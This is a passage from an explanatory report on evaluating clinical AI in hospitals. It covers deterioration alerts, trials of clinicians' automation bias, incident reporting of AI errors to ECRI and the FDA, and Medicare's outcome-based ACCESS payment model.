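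It also treats a rapid response call as a bad outcome, while the New Jersey researchers counted more assessments by the team as progress. Both views make sense, because a call can mean that ward staff acted early or that they waited until the patient was in danger. A hospital that monitors the number of calls needs to decide in advance whether it hopes to see more or fewer, and to track deaths and cardiac arrests as well.

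Some published comparisons are much weaker than their labels suggest. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* describes a non-randomised trial in which 2,906 patients set off an alert. Patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours formed the "AI-guided" group, and everyone else formed the "usual care" group. A patient whose heart stopped before staff responded would therefore be counted in the usual care group. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the AI-guided group and 2.07% of the usual care group. These percentages correspond to about 15 and 31 arrests, so a few such patients could explain much of the difference. As with the TREWS sepsis alert, quick responses may also be a sign of better care in general.

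The strongest evidence for a hospital alert comes from a randomised trial reported in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025). It tested a score based on patterns in what nurses write in the record, and covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units in two health systems. Mortality was 0.55% in units with the score and 0.95% in units without it, or one death fewer for every 250 admissions, according to NEJM Journal Watch. With 74 units, the peculiarities of any one ward matter much less than they did in New York. Still, a 42% difference in deaths is surprisingly large for a warning system, so other health systems have good reason to repeat the trial before expecting a benefit of that size.

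None of these studies shows what happened to patients who never set off an alert. *Moving from in silico to in clinico evaluations of machine learning-based interventions*, an editorial on the New York trial, points out that alerts direct resources towards some patients and away from others. A team responding to one patient is unavailable to others, so an evaluation should count deaths on the whole ward as well as among flagged patients.

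### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Researchers test automation bias by planting errors in an AI's advice and counting how many clinicians follow it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 cases and the AI's suggested rating was deliberately wrong in 12. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

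A short course does not seem to be enough to make physicians reliably catch AI errors. NEJM Journal Watch's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those given answers with planted errors scored significantly lower than those given sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

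Explanations don't reliably protect clinicians from AI errors either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Citations might work better, since a doctor can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer.

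The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source did.

These numbers are small, and the errors arose naturally, so the questions on which a source seemed to support a wrong answer may have been harder. Some of the overall gain may also come from a second look at each question, because no group reconsidered its answers without the AI. Even so, the finding matters for tools such as Duke's Scout, whose main safeguard is a link from each claim to its source. A citation usually helps the reader, since the AI was right on 93% of questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 66% of the others,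 but it protects least when a wrong answer comes with a plausible source.

Other studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they use a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Bad advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38 cases (7%), and good advice did the reverse in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a paper by the model's developers, reports that pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer in 0.2% of observations.

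Both percentages include cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and pathologists follow it in a tenth of those, they are misled in 0.2% of all cases. The rate is the same if the AI is wrong in 0.4% of cases and pathologists follow it in half of those, even though they are a good safety check in the first example and a poor one in the second. A hospital that wants to know how well its clinicians catch errors should therefore count only the cases in which the AI was wrong.

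Participants in these experiments know they are being studied, no patient is at risk, and planted errors are much more frequent than most real ones. It is hard to say which way these differences distort the results. People who see an error in every third case may grow suspicious, while a radiologist who has seen the AI be right 500 times in a row has more reason to stop checking. Clinicians may also be misled by wrong advice from people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a person.

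### The case against relying on the clinician

Regulators nonetheless expect clinicians to catch the errors. In *Clinician in the loop*, an article in The BMJ, Toro-Tobon (2026) argues that this policy moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot reliably protect patients. In the article's example, a specialist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the specialist accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it is harder, even for a specialist who is probably right, because they have to document the reason and reassure the patient, and may be liable if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

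In a Lancet viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval, according to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop* (2026).

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, objects to the idea that final responsibility belongs to the physician. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes Price's proposals. For now, regulators and hospitals should give clinicians a clear and limited role in checking AI, with training and continuing support. In the longer term, the FDA and bodies such as the Coalition for Health AI should evaluate tools for use with minimal supervision, and experts should then audit random samples of their output. Price argues that this would help poorer hospitals most, because they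 have the least time and expertise for checking.

An obvious drawback of the long-term plan is that an audit may find a fault only after it has harmed several patients, whereas a clinician can sometimes stop the first error. How serious this drawback is depends on how many errors clinicians catch and how often they reject correct advice.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases. Clinicians catch 40% of its errors, but they also replace 3% of its correct answers with wrong ones. They fix 80 errors and add 24, so the total falls from 200 to 144. If a better AI is wrong in only 50 cases, the same clinicians fix 20 errors and add about 29, so the total rises from 50 to 59. As AI improves, clinicians have to be more selective about overriding it to remain useful as a check. These totals don't reflect how serious each error is, though, and the 20 that clinicians catch may be the absurd and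 dangerous ones.

Some people conclude that the AI should decide alone. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that the investor Vinod Khosla, the health-technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue that keeping humans in the loop may eventually make care worse. It contrasts their view with a survey in which 99% of physicians said that doctors should keep final authority. Both the physicians and the three critics have a stake in the question.

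The trials give the argument some support. *AI Consilium* summarises two by Goh and colleagues. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than physicians without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but physicians with AI again did not clearly outperform the AI alone. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer models would probably do better alone. But these trials used written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. On a ward, much of the clinician's work is collecting those facts and noticing when the record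 is wrong.

### Better roles and better warnings

Clinicians may be better at checking AI recommendations if the software shows how reliable each one is likely to be. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal, both based on the average assessment from three other models. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other physicians (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

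The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. Other models may also spot planted errors more easily than a language model's natural errors, which they may share. If they share an error, a green light could appear on a wrong answer and do the same harm as a convincing citation. A hospital should test such a warning on real past errors before relying on it.

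In Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen list four things a clinician needs to be an effective check on AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene.

Lack of authority is a particular problem for nurses, who receive many of the alerts but cannot order most treatments. Suppose a hospital's protocol requires a nurse to draw blood for a sepsis work-up whenever the software raises an alert, and only a doctor may cancel the work-up. A nurse who knows that the patient's fast pulse comes from pain must either draw the blood anyway or spend time finding a doctor. If the nurse draws the blood, the log will show compliance, and the hospital may count the alert as accepted. The protocol will then keep the override rate low, whatever nurses think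 of the tool. San Diego's sepsis alert at least let nurses answer "no infection suspected". A hospital can go further by letting nurses pause a protocol while a doctor reviews the patient, and by recording a nurse's disagreement separately from what the nurse did.

Clinicians' time is easier to protect when the number of cases is fixed. After its trial, Mount Sinai adopted a simpler arrangement on its stepdown units, which care for stable patients who need close monitoring. Medical Xpress reports that intensive-care physicians visit the 15 highest-scoring patients each day and advise their care teams. These physicians have the expertise to disagree with the score and do not have to interrupt other work whenever it rises. But a patient who deteriorates an hour after the visit may have to wait until the next day unless someone on the ward notices. The hospital also uses the physicians' assessments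 as the correct answers when it retrains the model. Because the physicians see only the highest-scoring patients, they can identify false alarms but not patients the model missed.

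## Reports of AI errors and near misses

Hospital staff who notice a mistake by an AI tool can report it, and their reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to monitor. The reports can't show how often a tool fails, because most errors go unreported and the reports don't include how many times clinicians used the tool. Many reports of harm also omit AI even when it contributed.

### From the ward to the FDA

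Suppose an AI summary of a patient's chart omits a penicillin allergy, and a doctor who relies on the summary orders amoxicillin. If a pharmacist spots the allergy in time, this is a near miss. If not, the patient may have a severe reaction. Either way, staff can report it through the hospital's safety reporting system, and the safety team decides what to investigate. The hospital may also send the report to a patient safety organisation, a federally certified body that collects reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. ECRI says the one it runs with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices has gathered more than 8 million reports.

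The FDA's reporting rules apply only to medical devices, and a chart summary may not count as one. For devices, the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists these duties:

| Event involving a device | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | Must tell the FDA within 30 days |
| Serious injury | Must tell the manufacturer within 10 working days | Must tell the FDA within 30 days |
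| Malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | May report it but doesn't have to | Must tell the FDA within 30 days |

A report of a serious injury can take about six weeks to reach the FDA, and longer if the hospital is slow to connect the injury with the device. Manufacturers have to report dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, but hospitals have no duty to tell manufacturers about the malfunctions they see, so a manufacturer may never hear about a near miss.

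It is also hard to tell whether an AI tool has malfunctioned. FDA rules define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its specifications or perform as intended. A sepsis model with a sensitivity of 60% can miss a case while working as specified.

### Why AI's part goes unrecorded

In the allergy example, a nurse would probably report a medication error. The nurse may not know that the doctor had read a summary, or that software wrote it. In a discussion covered by Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Nicoleta Economou, who directs AI evaluation and governance at Duke Health, said that many settings have no consistent way to link a safety event to a specific AI system. Raj Ratwani, who leads a human factors research centre at MedStar Health, said that staff may blame something completely different.

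Errors that nobody notices produce no reports. Ratwani described simulations in which 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient. MedStar found several errors in each consultation when it evaluated AI scribes. A busy doctor who notices one will probably correct the note without reporting the error.

Hospitals may also hesitate to record that their software contributed to an injury because they could be held liable. Contracts for health record software typically protect the vendor and leave the liability with the hospital, and Ratwani sees the same happening with AI. US law keeps most material that hospitals prepare for a patient safety organisation out of lawsuits, which should remove some of the worry.

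MedStar, like Duke, lets staff mark AI's involvement when they report a safety event. Duke, which manages more than 100 algorithms, has also opened an inbox for problems that are not safety events, so that its AI governance team hears about minor faults before they cause harm. Ratwani called MedStar's option to mark AI's involvement "a weak solution" that won't catch much, since it works only if the person filling in the form suspects the AI. MedStar therefore plans to test its AI tools regularly, much as the Leapfrog Group, a US hospital-safety nonprofit, tests hospitals' decision-support software. Such tests can find errors that nobody has noticed in patient care.

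If a hospital instead filled in the AI field automatically, using logs of which tools ran before the event, it might mark almost every report about an inpatient as involving AI, because a sepsis model may score every inpatient every 15 minutes. A report would be more useful if it recorded which tool and version produced the output, what appeared on the screen and whether anyone acted on it. The safety team could add these details during its review so that a nurse wouldn't have to look them up at the end of a shift.

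The FDA's form has a similar gap, as the American Hospital Association has complained. The agency is replacing its separate reporting databases with a single system for all the products it regulates. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters* says the device database was due to move in May 2026. The FDA promises more standardised reports and better analysis, but its description of the system doesn't mention a field for AI's role in an event.

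### ECRI's reporting network and survey

ECRI (2026) announced on 25 August that it was expanding its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI. The network has taken reports about medical devices and other health technology since 1972. It now has a specific route for suspected AI errors, including those that staff catch before they reach a patient. It accepts reports about any AI tool used in patient care, so it could cover a chart summary that falls outside the FDA's rules. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. Reports about AI had begun to arrive by mid-November, according to Health Data Management.

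With the announcement, ECRI published a survey of 124 people, "mostly quality, safety, risk or compliance leaders". In the past year, 31% (about 38 people) had encountered an AI output that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent (about 11 people) reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

ECRI doesn't say how it recruited the respondents, and people who answer a safety organisation's survey may be unusually alert to errors. Even if they were a random sample of such leaders, the 9% would be compatible with a true figure from 5% to 15%. The survey also counts respondents rather than outputs, so someone who saw one bad summary all year counts the same as someone who saw a hundred, and nobody checked whether the outputs were wrong.

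The most useful result may be that 35% were unsure, since many of these people are responsible for knowing about such errors. The fact that 34% had seen none is not strong evidence that their tools work well. Respondents encountered AI scribes more than any other kind of tool (37%), and MedStar's evaluations suggest that errors in scribes' drafts are common, but safety leaders may rarely see those drafts.

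ECRI's *AI Resources* lists AI as the top health technology hazard for 2025 and the misuse of chatbots as the top hazard for 2026. Both rankings came before the network had a dedicated way to report AI errors, so they probably reflect expert judgment more than a count of AI reports.

### A heart monitor and a surgical navigation system

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA from 2021 to October 2025 that concerned products on the agency's list of AI devices (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026). Only about 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Many of the others may have nothing to do with AI, since a device on the list can also fail for reasons such as a flat battery. Some may involve AI without the person who wrote the report knowing it.

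Medtronic's LINQ heart monitors, which doctors implant under the skin, use AI to reduce false alerts about abnormal heart rhythms. At least 16 reports said the monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, though none mentioned an injury. Medtronic told Reuters it had reviewed all 16 episodes and that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to data display problems, and had told the FDA that some resulted from "user confusion". It declined to explain every incident fully, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

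If Medtronic is right, 16 is far too high a count of AI failures. Hospitals should still care about the display problems, because a doctor can't act on a rhythm that never appears on the screen. The one confirmed miss also doesn't prove that the AI malfunctioned, since Medtronic warns in its own literature that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms.

The second, more serious case involves the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury during the system's first three years or so on the market. Its supplier, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021, and the FDA has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports alleged that the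 system had misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments.

Two patients who had strokes after an artery was damaged during surgery have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the TruDi device or its AI and any injury, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when the events occurred. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two strokes are not independent evidence about the device.

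Reports rose from about three a year to about 25. This would be alarming if surgeons used TruDi as often as before, but if the number of operations with TruDi also rose ninefold, say from 2,000 to 18,000 a year, the rate of reports would be about the same. The reports don't include the number of operations, and they aren't enough to establish whether the AI gave wrong information in any of these cases. To find out, investigators would need logs from the operations and a comparison with similar operations that used the older software, and the increase is a good reason to ask for both.

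### What a count of reports means

The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that reports alone can't establish how common an event is or what caused it. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and people filing reports don't have to verify that the device was at fault. The agency may also receive several reports of the same incident.

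The timing of reports can also mislead. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) describes a study of late reports about medical devices, not only those with AI, in which three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the reports. One of them, Becton Dickinson, said its reports came from a search through 2 million old service records, not from complaints it had been slow to pass on. A sudden rise in reports may therefore mean only that a company has started searching its old records.

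Press coverage can have a similar effect. In March 2026, after the Reuters investigation, the AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, added an entry for a TruDi operation performed in June 2022. Counting entries by the date they were added would place that injury nearly four years too late.

A hospital that improves its reporting will have the same difficulty. Suppose AI contributes to 200 errors a year and staff report 2% of them, or four. The hospital adds an AI field to its form and trains staff to use it, and they begin to report 10%. If the hospital also fixes its worst tool and halves the errors to 100, it will receive ten reports, more than twice as many as before, even though its care has become safer.

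Recalls are stronger evidence than reports, because a company or regulator has usually confirmed a fault. Reuters cites a review by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. But a recall of an AI device may concern its hardware or an ordinary software bug.

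Reports are most useful for finding faults that nobody expected. One report to the FDA alleged that Sonio Detect, an AI tool for prenatal ultrasound, mislabeled parts of the fetus. The report mentioned no harm, and the tool's owner, Samsung Medison, said that it did not indicate a safety issue. A hospital that measured only how often the software detected abnormalities might not have thought to check the labels.

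A single error report can't show how often an error occurs, but it can show a hospital where to look, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. If a summary omitted a penicillin allergy that appeared only in a scanned letter, the hospital can search for every patient whose allergy is recorded in the same way and compare their summaries with their charts. If 120 of 400 such summaries omit the allergy, the failure rate for that kind of record is 30%.

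### ECRI's work with the FDA

ECRI, which has a contract to monitor AI devices for the FDA, could supply such totals across many hospitals. It will collect data from hospitals and test selected devices in its own laboratory, according to the Taiwanese journalist 康 (2026) in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*. The laboratory tests can help explain bad results in hospitals. If a device works well in the laboratory but badly in a hospital, the cause may be the hospital's equipment, patients or workflow.

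ECRI is still recruiting the hospitals. Health Data Management reports that Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, described the contract at a health technology conference on 18 November 2026 but gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals. The project will probably cover only a small share of the more than 1,600 AI devices the FDA has authorised. To calculate error rates, ECRI will also need the hospitals' ground-truth labels and records of how often they used each device.

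Schabacker advises hospitals to settle before a failure who can override a device at once, who can suspend it across a unit, and who can bring it back into use, according to Health Data Management. During a sinus operation, the surgeon has to be able to ignore the navigation system immediately. A manager on call day and night could suspend it in every operating room, while the decision to restart it can wait until engineers and surgeons find the fault. Drills can show whether staff know whom to call. The hospital's protocol should also tell staff to save the device's logs and note its software version before anyone restarts or updates it, because investigators will need both to work out whether the AI was at fault.

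## How payment and permission are being tied to measured outcomes

Payers can hold back part of a payment until patients improve, which gives hospitals and vendors a financial reason to measure results. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began doing this in July 2026 for technology-supported care of chronic conditions outside hospital. In November the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued a roadmap that would extend outcome-based payment to more kinds of AI and let AI tools work with less supervision if the evidence supports it.

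### Four ways to pay for clinical AI

| Form of payment | What the payer pays for | What it rewards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per use | Each scan, test or visit | Using the tool more | Overuse |
| Fixed hospital payment | One sum for a whole inpatient stay | Tools that make the stay cheaper | Little reward for benefits after discharge |
| Shared savings | Part of any fall in spending on a group of patients | Tools that prevent expensive care | Hard to tell which tool saved the money |
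| By outcome | Full payment only if enough patients reach health targets | Improvement in whatever the payer measures | Everything depends on the choice of targets |

In *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that assesses digital health products, argues against paying per use. Ordinary fees are based on the assumption that more care takes more of a clinician's time, which limits how much anyone can bill. Software has no such limit. If Medicare paid a hospital $50 each time a program estimated heart risk from a chest scan, and each run cost the hospital $1, the hospital would net $490,000 a year from 10,000 scans and $2.45 million from 50,000, whether or not the extra 40,000 patients benefited. A tool that only assists doctors can also raise spending, because if it shortens visits and the fee stays the same, doctors can bill for more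 visits.

These conclusions come from a closed workshop in May 2026 with leaders from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms, universities and federal agencies. The conclusions are based on reasoning about incentives rather than measurements of overuse. Per-use payment also has the advantage of getting tools into use. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that health systems have favoured administrative AI, where the financial return is more reliable, because there is no standard way to pay for clinical AI.

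CMS knows how to price a cotton swab or the wear on a CT scanner, but an algorithm that predicts heart risk from a CT scan is much harder to price (Palmer, 2026, *CMS signals intent to revamp how it pays for clinical software*).

For most inpatient care, Medicare pays the hospital a fixed sum per stay that depends mainly on the patient's diagnosis and treatment. The hospital gets nothing extra for using AI, so it has no reason to run a tool needlessly and must recover the tool's cost from savings. Suppose a deterioration alert costs $200,000 a year and prevents 50 transfers to intensive care that would have cost the hospital $5,000 each. The hospital gains $50,000. If the alert instead prevented disabilities that lead to months in a nursing home, patients and insurers would get the savings and the hospital would lose $200,000.

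Shared savings can correct this because they reflect spending after discharge. An accountable care organisation (ACO), a group of doctors and hospitals responsible for the total cost of a set of patients, keeps part of the difference if spending falls below a benchmark. But if a patient with diabetes uses a coaching app, a remote monitor and a new drug, and spending falls by $1,000, nobody can say how much the app saved, so its vendor will find it hard to negotiate a price. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations with ACO contracts in which only a third had adopted digital health technology for a common, high-priority chronic condition, so the incentive seems weak in practice.

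### Medicare's ACCESS model

ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions) is a ten-year voluntary programme that began on 5 July 2026. It covers outpatient care for chronic conditions. It does not pay for sepsis alerts, scan-reading software or any other tool that hospitals use on inpatients.

CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* requires participating organisations to enrol in Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' and outpatient services, and to appoint a physician as medical director. Digital health companies and hospitals' outpatient practices can join if they meet these conditions, but laboratories and suppliers of medical equipment can't. Patients must have original Medicare rather than a private Medicare Advantage plan. They choose whether to enrol, and can leave or switch after 90 days. CMS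 also randomly assigns some people to a control group that cannot enrol, so that it can evaluate the programme.

Participants do not have to use AI, but CMS expects many to. One of its examples is an AI-guided exercise programme overseen by a physical therapist. The amounts below come from CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, which applies through December 2027.

| Track | Who qualifies | What has to improve or stay under control | First year | Follow-on year |
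|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | People with high blood pressure, or two of: abnormal blood fats, excess weight, prediabetes | Blood pressure and weight; also cholesterol or blood sugar, depending on the condition | $360 | $180 |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | People with diabetes, moderate chronic kidney disease or artery disease | Blood pressure and weight; also cholesterol or blood sugar, depending on the condition | $420 | $210 |
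| Musculoskeletal | People with muscle, bone or joint pain for over three months | Pain and physical function, as patients report them | $180 | None |
| Behavioural health | People with depression or anxiety | Symptom scores | $180 | $90 |

These are the most an organisation can receive for one patient in a year. The lower rate also applies to most new patients who already meet every target when they enrol. Medicare pays other companies separately for drugs, laboratory tests and scans, in the usual way.

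CMS sets most targets relative to the patient's starting point. For systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading), a patient meets the target by finishing below 130 or by dropping at least 15 points. Someone who starts at 160 meets it at 145, although CMS still regards a reading below 130 as the clinical goal. The next year's target is a further 15-point drop from the new baseline, or a reading below 130. Relative targets give organisations less reason to turn away patients whose blood pressure is far above 130. But blood pressure varies, and people who enrol after an unusually high reading will often have a lower one next time even without treatment. CMS can use the control group to estimate how much of the improvement would have happened anyway, but the payment formula doesn't subtract it.

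A patient counts as a success only if they meet every target that applies to them. If patients had an independent 80% chance of meeting each target, 64% of those with two targets would succeed, but only 41% of those with four. The real gap is probably smaller, because losing weight can improve several measures at once. Still, an organisation whose patients have more conditions could earn less for equally good care.

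Patients who stop responding stay in the calculation, and a missing final result counts as a failure. Organisations may report final results early (up to 90 days before the end of the year in the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks), and a success still counts if the patient later relapses.

### One organisation's payment

Suppose an organisation enrols 1,000 patients in the early cardio-kidney-metabolic track and treats them all for a year. Medicare's share of the $360 is 80%, or $288 per patient and $288,000 in total. Patients owe the other $72 each, but the organisation may waive this for everyone. CMS pays $24 a month for each patient until it has paid half of the $288, and withholds the rest until the results are in.

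The organisation earns the full amount if at least 50% of its patients meet all their targets. If fewer do, CMS pays a fraction of the full amount, calculated by dividing the share of patients who met all their targets by 50%, but never less than half.

| Patients who meet all their targets | Share of full payment | Total from Medicare | Part released after the year ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 (56%) | 100% | $288,000 | $144,000 |
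| 400 (40%) | 80% | $230,400 | $86,400 |
| 200 (20%) | 50% | $144,000 | $0 |

Each additional success between 250 and 500 is worth $576. Outside that range, an additional success is worth nothing, although CMS can remove organisations with very poor results.

A second adjustment discourages duplicate Medicare spending on the same care. If a patient in the musculoskeletal track starts physical therapy for the same back pain with another provider, that counts as substitute spending. An organisation avoids this cut if at least 90% of its patients go without such services. If only 80% do, it gets 80 ÷ 90, or 89%, of the full amount. The cut cannot exceed 25%, and CMS applies only the larger of the two adjustments. With 560 successes and 80% of patients going without substitute services, the organisation in the example would lose $32,000. With 400 successes, it would lose nothing more, because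 the cut for missed health targets is already larger.

*CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that CMS will extend ACCESS to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorder and smoking cessation in 2027. News of the expansion came in mid-September 2026, ten weeks after the programme began. CMS decided to expand without knowing whether ACCESS improves health or saves money, because the first patients won't complete a year until July 2027 and organisations then have another 60 days to report.

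### What carries over to hospitals

A hospital could use parts of this design in its vendor contracts. It might pay half of the licence fee monthly and the rest only if the tool meets an agreed target. It could also judge results across all patients and count missing data against the vendor. A randomised control group would be even more useful because, as discussed earlier, alerts can change the outcomes they predict.

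The targets are harder to transfer to hospitals. A clinic can compare a patient's blood pressure with their reading a year earlier, but a patient who arrives with sepsis has no comparable starting point. The hospital has to compare deaths with the number expected among equally sick patients, which requires risk adjustment.

Chance can also hide a tool's effect on deaths. If a hospital treats 500 patients with sepsis a year and expects 10% to die, it expects 50 deaths, but chance alone will usually put the number between 37 and 63. A tool that cut mortality by a tenth would save five lives a year, too few to detect in one year's figures. A payment tied to those figures would mostly reward luck. Combining data from several years or many hospitals would help. A payer could also use process measures, such as how promptly patients get antibiotics, which respond faster but are less direct evidence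 of patients' health.

Participants in PHTI's workshop similarly agreed that tools that monitor intensive care patients for deterioration need a different form of payment from tools that manage blood pressure, because the two differ in their value to the health system, the supervision they need and how soon they affect patients.

### The roadmap of November 2026

According to Bettelheim, CMS's roadmap proposes a "better than today" standard for the safety and effectiveness of clinical AI. The standard compares AI with the care patients get now, including its delays and avoidable mistakes, rather than with perfect care. This is reasonable, since a patient who waits four months for a specialist may be better off with an imperfect tool this week.

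The standard is hard to apply because the result depends on which care the tool is compared with and what is measured. A sepsis model might do better than night-time care at a small rural hospital but worse than the staff of a large academic one. Penda Health's AI Consult would meet the standard if judged by clinicians' errors, but not clearly if judged by patients' health.

A net gain can also hide new harms. If doctors miss 100 of 1,000 cancers and an AI tool misses 80, the tool is better overall. But if the doctors would have found 30 of those 80, those 30 patients are worse off with the tool. A hospital can discover this only by comparing the doctors' and the tool's results case by case.

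To apply the standard, a hospital needs to measure its care before the tool arrives, which takes effort. At an event in September 2026, a federal official said the government wanted only "exactly what is necessary to make sure the technology is working" and not causing harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*. Light reporting would suit small hospitals, but it could leave too little data to show whether care has improved, particularly for small groups of patients.

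Under the roadmap, CMS would also tie permission to evidence, starting with lower-risk uses and allowing more autonomy if the results support it. PHTI describes possible stages for blood pressure care. At first, a clinician adjusts the drugs at each visit. Next, AI watches readings between visits and drafts changes for a clinician to approve. Finally, AI changes the dose itself with little clinical involvement. Utah is already testing AI for prescription refills, though Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, said at the September event that some refills need a physician's judgment.

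An AI's error rate when clinicians review its work can be misleading about its error rate without review. Suppose AI drafts 1,000 dose changes, 40 of them wrong, and clinicians catch 30 of the errors. Ten reach patients, an error rate of 1%. If the regulator or hospital then ends the review because the rate is so low, the rate will rise to 4%. The decision should be based on the AI's original drafts, so the hospital has to keep them.

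The roadmap proposes paying for outcomes in AI-supported prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching as well as chronic disease care. CMS wants to extend ACCESS to primary care and work with states to test new forms of payment in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

### What is in force and what is proposed

| Policy | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ACCESS, four original tracks | In force since 5 July 2026 |
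| ACCESS for lung disease, substance use and smoking | Announced for 2027 |
| ACCESS for primary care | Aim in the roadmap |
| Use of AI to support Medicare's annual wellness visits | Clarified in the final physician payment rule for 2027 |
| Medicare payment for AI software as a service | Recognised in a November payment rule, but CMS is still working out how to value some services |
| "Better than today" standard and staged autonomy | Direction in the roadmap, with no binding force |
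| New payment tests in Medicaid | Proposed in the roadmap |

Medicare is testing payment by outcome for chronic care through ACCESS, but it would pay for AI diagnostic software by use. In its proposed outpatient rule for 2027, CMS suggested a payment category for this software and called it an interim policy, according to Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*. CMS asked whether to pay in full or at a discount when a hospital bills for the software alongside other procedures. Under either option, the hospital would earn more by using the software more.

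### The case for paying by outcome

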